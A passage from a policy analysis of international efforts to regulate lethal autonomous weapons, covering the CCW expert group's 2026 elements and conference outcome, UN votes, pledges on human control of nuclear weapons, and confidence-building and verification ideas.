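The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as those on mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

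In 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) repeated that mandate. The elements are possible contents of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty. The group adopted them on 4 September 2026.

They include a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described one as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained hours before the group adopted its report that delegates understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. On that understanding, as under the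 American directive, picking out one particular enemy formation counts as choosing the targets, but specifying only a class of objects does not.

On this reading, a gun would still meet the definition even if a government called it defensive or promised not to use its automatic mode. The American directive, by contrast, exempts some weapons based on their intended use. It is less clear whether the definition covers a defence that can hit only uncrewed missiles, because the definition also refers to lethal effects.

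The elements call for states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). States should set appropriate limits on an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

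These are much the same operating limits that a careful navy would set for a ship's gun, and some would reduce the risk of escalation. A time limit, for example, would have disarmed the submersible in Leys's scenario before it sank a cruiser during a ceasefire. But the elements address compliance with the laws of war, and a lawful shot at a warship can still start a war. The word "appropriate" also leaves a great deal to each government's judgment, since one might think two hours appropriate and another two months.

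Several governments made sure that the text would not restrict them. Türkiye told the group that it read "must" as describing only each state's existing obligations, and that references to control do not require constant direct human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the group finished, records Russia asking that each state choose its own forms of control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

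The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted a stronger text. Commenting on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) asked delegates to keep the draft's definition and prohibitions. In a summary of its proposals, the ICRC (2026) also restated the limits on targets from its proposed treaty. The group could not agree on a ban on targeting people. It also left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, although the ICRC said such a ban had broad support.

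### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. 日本時事新聞 sets out the main proposals and the result.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
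| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The talks ended early on 21 November. The conference endorsed the elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument. The group's 2028 report must also recommend whether members should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

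Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the support, because Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The most prominent opponents were the United States, which argued that governments can revise a voluntary text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification, and Russia, which held that existing law is enough. China had asked in September only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

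The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss are right that writing an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But members have put off the question that divides them most, and the 2028 recommendation also needs consensus, so any of the states that blocked a protocol in 2026 can block one again.

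The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. In 2025 a draft resolution called on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge them to begin negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons as recently as 2024.

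The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might protect civilians in many wars even if the largest military powers stayed out. It would do much less to prevent escalation, which depends on how two rivals' forces react to each other. If only one rival joins, its restraint may not be enough to end an exchange. A weak rule that both the United States and China accept could do more to prevent a war between them than a strict rule that neither accepts.

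### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, though it was short and not legally binding.

In a 2022 joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined either statement. Russia's absence matters because Russia may still run part of the Soviet Perimeter system.

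In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote is compatible with the Lima statement, because the resolution covers the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons as well as the decision itself. The vote also shows that a government can support human control in general and still resist international rules about those systems.

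The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A president could comply with it while having only ten minutes to decide, based on a single alarm and a list of options written by a computer.

A leader could also easily misunderstand the alarm. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm once every ten years. False alarms are then 100 times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If the screen shows that the system is "99% reliable", meaning that it catches 99% of attacks, a frightened leader may take this for a 99% chance that missiles are on their way. Confirmation from a second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100 would raise the chance that the alarm is real to about 50%,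 provided the two sensors don't share a fault. That is still far too low to justify retaliating under most views of the harms involved. A pledge about warning could require that second sensor and a screen that shows how often past alarms were false, a figure that the officer who doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 did not have.

As written, the three Western governments' word "informing" covers warning and advice. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, since an officer who glances at the software's assessment before passing it on is involved. The pledges do not cover conventional defences, even though an automatic shot at a submarine or an early-warning aircraft could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Nor do they cover what happens after launch. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. A person could order its launch, which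 would satisfy the pledge, but the war could end while the torpedo was still travelling.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The widest set of promises on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in February 2023 and revised that November. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

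The states endorsing the Declaration say they will test military AI throughout its life, train its users not to trust it too much, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also undertake to build in ways to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for instance by switching a system off. The February version also included a promise of human control over nuclear use, but the November version did not. The Declaration has no inspectors, and states do not have to report what they have done. Most of the promises concern a state's own forces, so they are more useful against accidents than against misreading or a clash between two countries' automated systems.

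The Declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the same summit, 57 states, including the United States and China, signed a separate call to action. Russia did not take part. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign.

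The three texts differ, so the falling number of signatures does not by itself prove that governments care less. Some may have disliked the detail, and others may have hesitated to sign without the United States. The United States and China, the two countries whose forces are most likely to meet in the Pacific, both endorsed the vaguest text but not the latest one.

### Measures that could interrupt an escalation

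Rival states that will not accept limits on their weapons may still accept confidence-building measures, which make each side less likely to misread the other. Several such measures already exist, though none was designed for autonomous weapons.

| Measure | Where it interrupts escalation | Existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Between a mistaken shot and the reply | US–Soviet line, 1963; US–China defence line, 2008 |
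| Duty to report accidents | Before the other side guesses at the cause | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 |
| Notice of tests | Before a test looks like an attack | US–Soviet agreement on ballistic missile launches, 1988 |
| Rules for encounters | Before a manoeuvre looks like an attack | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972; voluntary code for Pacific navies, 2014 |
| Closed areas | Before the two sides' machines meet | "Special caution areas" in a US–Soviet agreement, 1989 |
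| Visible sign of a system's mode | When the other side judges whether a person ordered a manoeuvre | None for weapons |

A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Hotlines are also slow. In the earlier example of one response every ten seconds, a call that takes ten minutes to arrange begins after about 60 responses. Hotlines are therefore a poor defence against a fast exchange unless something else, such as a cap or a pause built into the systems, has already slowed it down. They are much better suited to a single mistaken shot, because the side that fired can say at once that it was a mistake and that it has switched every similar battery to manual mode.

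The 1971 agreement goes further than a hotline by requiring each side to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty applies whether the warning comes from a trained network or an older radar. Extending it to China would be one of the simpler useful steps, since neither side would have to reveal how its software works.

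Notice of a test launch has to reach the people monitoring the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case that holds his nuclear communications equipment. With automated warning, someone would also have to enter the notice into the software. The system should then flag a matching track as an expected test but keep following it, because an attacker could exploit a system that ignored such tracks.

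### An incidents agreement for machines

The most detailed idea starts from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that some collided. Under the 1972 agreement, ships keep clear of the other side's formations, do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships, and use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. The two navies exchange information about incidents and meet every year to review them. American naval officers credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. It did not end deliberate ones. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

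CNAS proposed a version for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could require uncrewed boats to keep a set distance from the other side's vessels and not to point fire-control radars at them. It could also require an owner who lost contact with an armed system to announce the loss, the system's last known position and when its authority to fire would expire. After an incident, officers would meet to compare records.

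Some of the old rules would need rewriting for machines, because a captain can judge what counts as simulating an attack but a runtime monitor needs a numerical limit. The 1972 agreement deliberately set no fixed distances. A fixed distance would be easier to enforce on machines but also easier to abuse. If an uncrewed boat must stay 500 metres from a rival's ship, the rival can push it out of any channel by sailing towards it. The agreement would also need to specify who gives way, as the ordinary rules against collisions at sea do.

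Navies would also have less reason to follow the new agreement than the old one. The captains of 1972 had a strong personal reason to follow the rules, since a collision could kill them and their crews. A navy that risks only a cheap uncrewed boat has less to lose by harassing a rival. The annual meetings might therefore matter more, because officers would have to answer questions about a pattern of behaviour even if it had harmed no crew.

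It is harder to decide whether governments should answer for a machine's shot exactly as if an officer had ordered it. This rule would give them a good reason to set tight limits on their machines, and it would stop an aggressor from using a malfunction as an excuse. But a government that must treat every accident as its own act may find it harder to back down. A better rule would make the government that owns the machine pay for the damage and promptly explain the shot, without requiring either side to treat it as intended.

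CNAS also suggested closing some areas to autonomous systems. This prevents the first encounter, so it does not depend on anyone interpreting a machine's behaviour correctly. Such closures would be easiest where neither side has much to defend, and hardest around a disputed island, where agreeing to keep out could look like giving up a claim. Governments might avoid that by closing the area for a few months at a time and stating in writing that the closure does not affect anyone's claim.

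The last idea is to mark a system with a coloured light or coded radio signal that shows others its mode. Some American states already allow Mercedes cars to show turquoise lights when driving themselves. At sea, such a light might lead a captain to read an erratic approach as a software fault instead of a threat, and to leave more room. But a change of mode can also be a show of resolve, as in RAND's war game, and a light would not show why the mode changed. It would also let an enemy identify the boats that nobody was watching. Marking therefore suits peacetime patrols, where avoiding a misunderstanding matters more than surprise.

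### Can anyone check?

Arms control has relied on counting weapons. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, and satellites can photograph bombers on a runway. Autonomy is harder to check this way because it is mostly software, and a gun that fires only with a person's approval looks the same as one that fires by itself.

Inspectors could in principle read the software. Suppose a force has 100 batteries and has secretly loaded a forbidden version onto 10 of them. Inspectors who check 20 chosen at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the result would hold only for that day, because the force could load the forbidden version onto all 100 after the inspectors leave. Inspection would also show a rival the target profiles and thresholds, which it would need to get a missile past the batteries. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms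 Control Is So Rare* (2020) that agreements often fail because the openness needed to prove compliance gives away too much, and this problem looks severe for autonomous weapons.

One option is for governments to share tests while keeping their software secret. They could agree on a set of recorded tracks, including airliners, damaged aircraft and false signals, and on how to score the results. Each government would then test its own systems and publish the score. A state could cheat by tuning its software to the test or by using different software in the field, so a good score proves little if a state is determined to cheat. Shared tests are more useful for preventing accidents that even hostile governments want to avoid, such as shooting down an airliner, because they would reveal failures that a careless government had missed.

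Another reply is to check after something has gone wrong, as civil aviation already does. After an Iranian battery shot down flight 752, Iran sent the aircraft's recorders to Paris, where French specialists read them with other countries' investigators present. But Iran took more than six months to send them, and the recorders belonged to the airliner, not the battery. For weapons, each side could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with a neutral body, without revealing their contents. After an incident, the owner would release only the relevant hour of logs, and the neutral body could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. This cannot prevent the first shot, and it is too slow to stop retaliation within minutes. It could still help two governments that want to stop escalating, by giving the injured side a reason to believe that the shot was an accident. The injured side could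 also draw conclusions from a refusal to release the logs.

States can also make promises about conduct that others can see. A rival can use radar to check whether a patrol boat has stayed outside a closed area, but has no such way to check whether the boat is choosing its own targets. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, a promise other countries can check because such tests leave debris that radar can track. Rules about distance, area and the direction of fire are therefore easier to verify than rules about autonomy, and they more directly limit the actions that make an opponent shoot back.

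Where conduct is not enough, a government can send a costly signal, a step that would set back a state that meant to cheat. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be sincere or deceptive. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of deceptive ones would make a public promise, the promise raises the rival's confidence that the government is sincere only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose 60% of sincere governments would physically remove the circuits that allow automatic fire, but only 10% of deceptive ones would. Seeing the circuits removed raises the rival's confidence from 50% to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why a change to hardware is more convincing than a promise. A government could go back on a promise overnight with a software update, but rebuilding the circuits takes time and workshops, and a rival has some chance of noticing.

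How much protection a state gives up by sending such a signal depends on the weapon. A sentry gun on a quiet border could lose its automatic mode with little danger to the guards, who usually have time to look before they fire. A ship that gave up automatic fire would lose one of its two shots at a supersonic missile, and few navies would accept that to reassure a rival. For ships, a more realistic signal is to keep automatic fire but limit its reach, for example by allowing it only on short-range guns that cannot hit anything beyond the ship's immediate surroundings.
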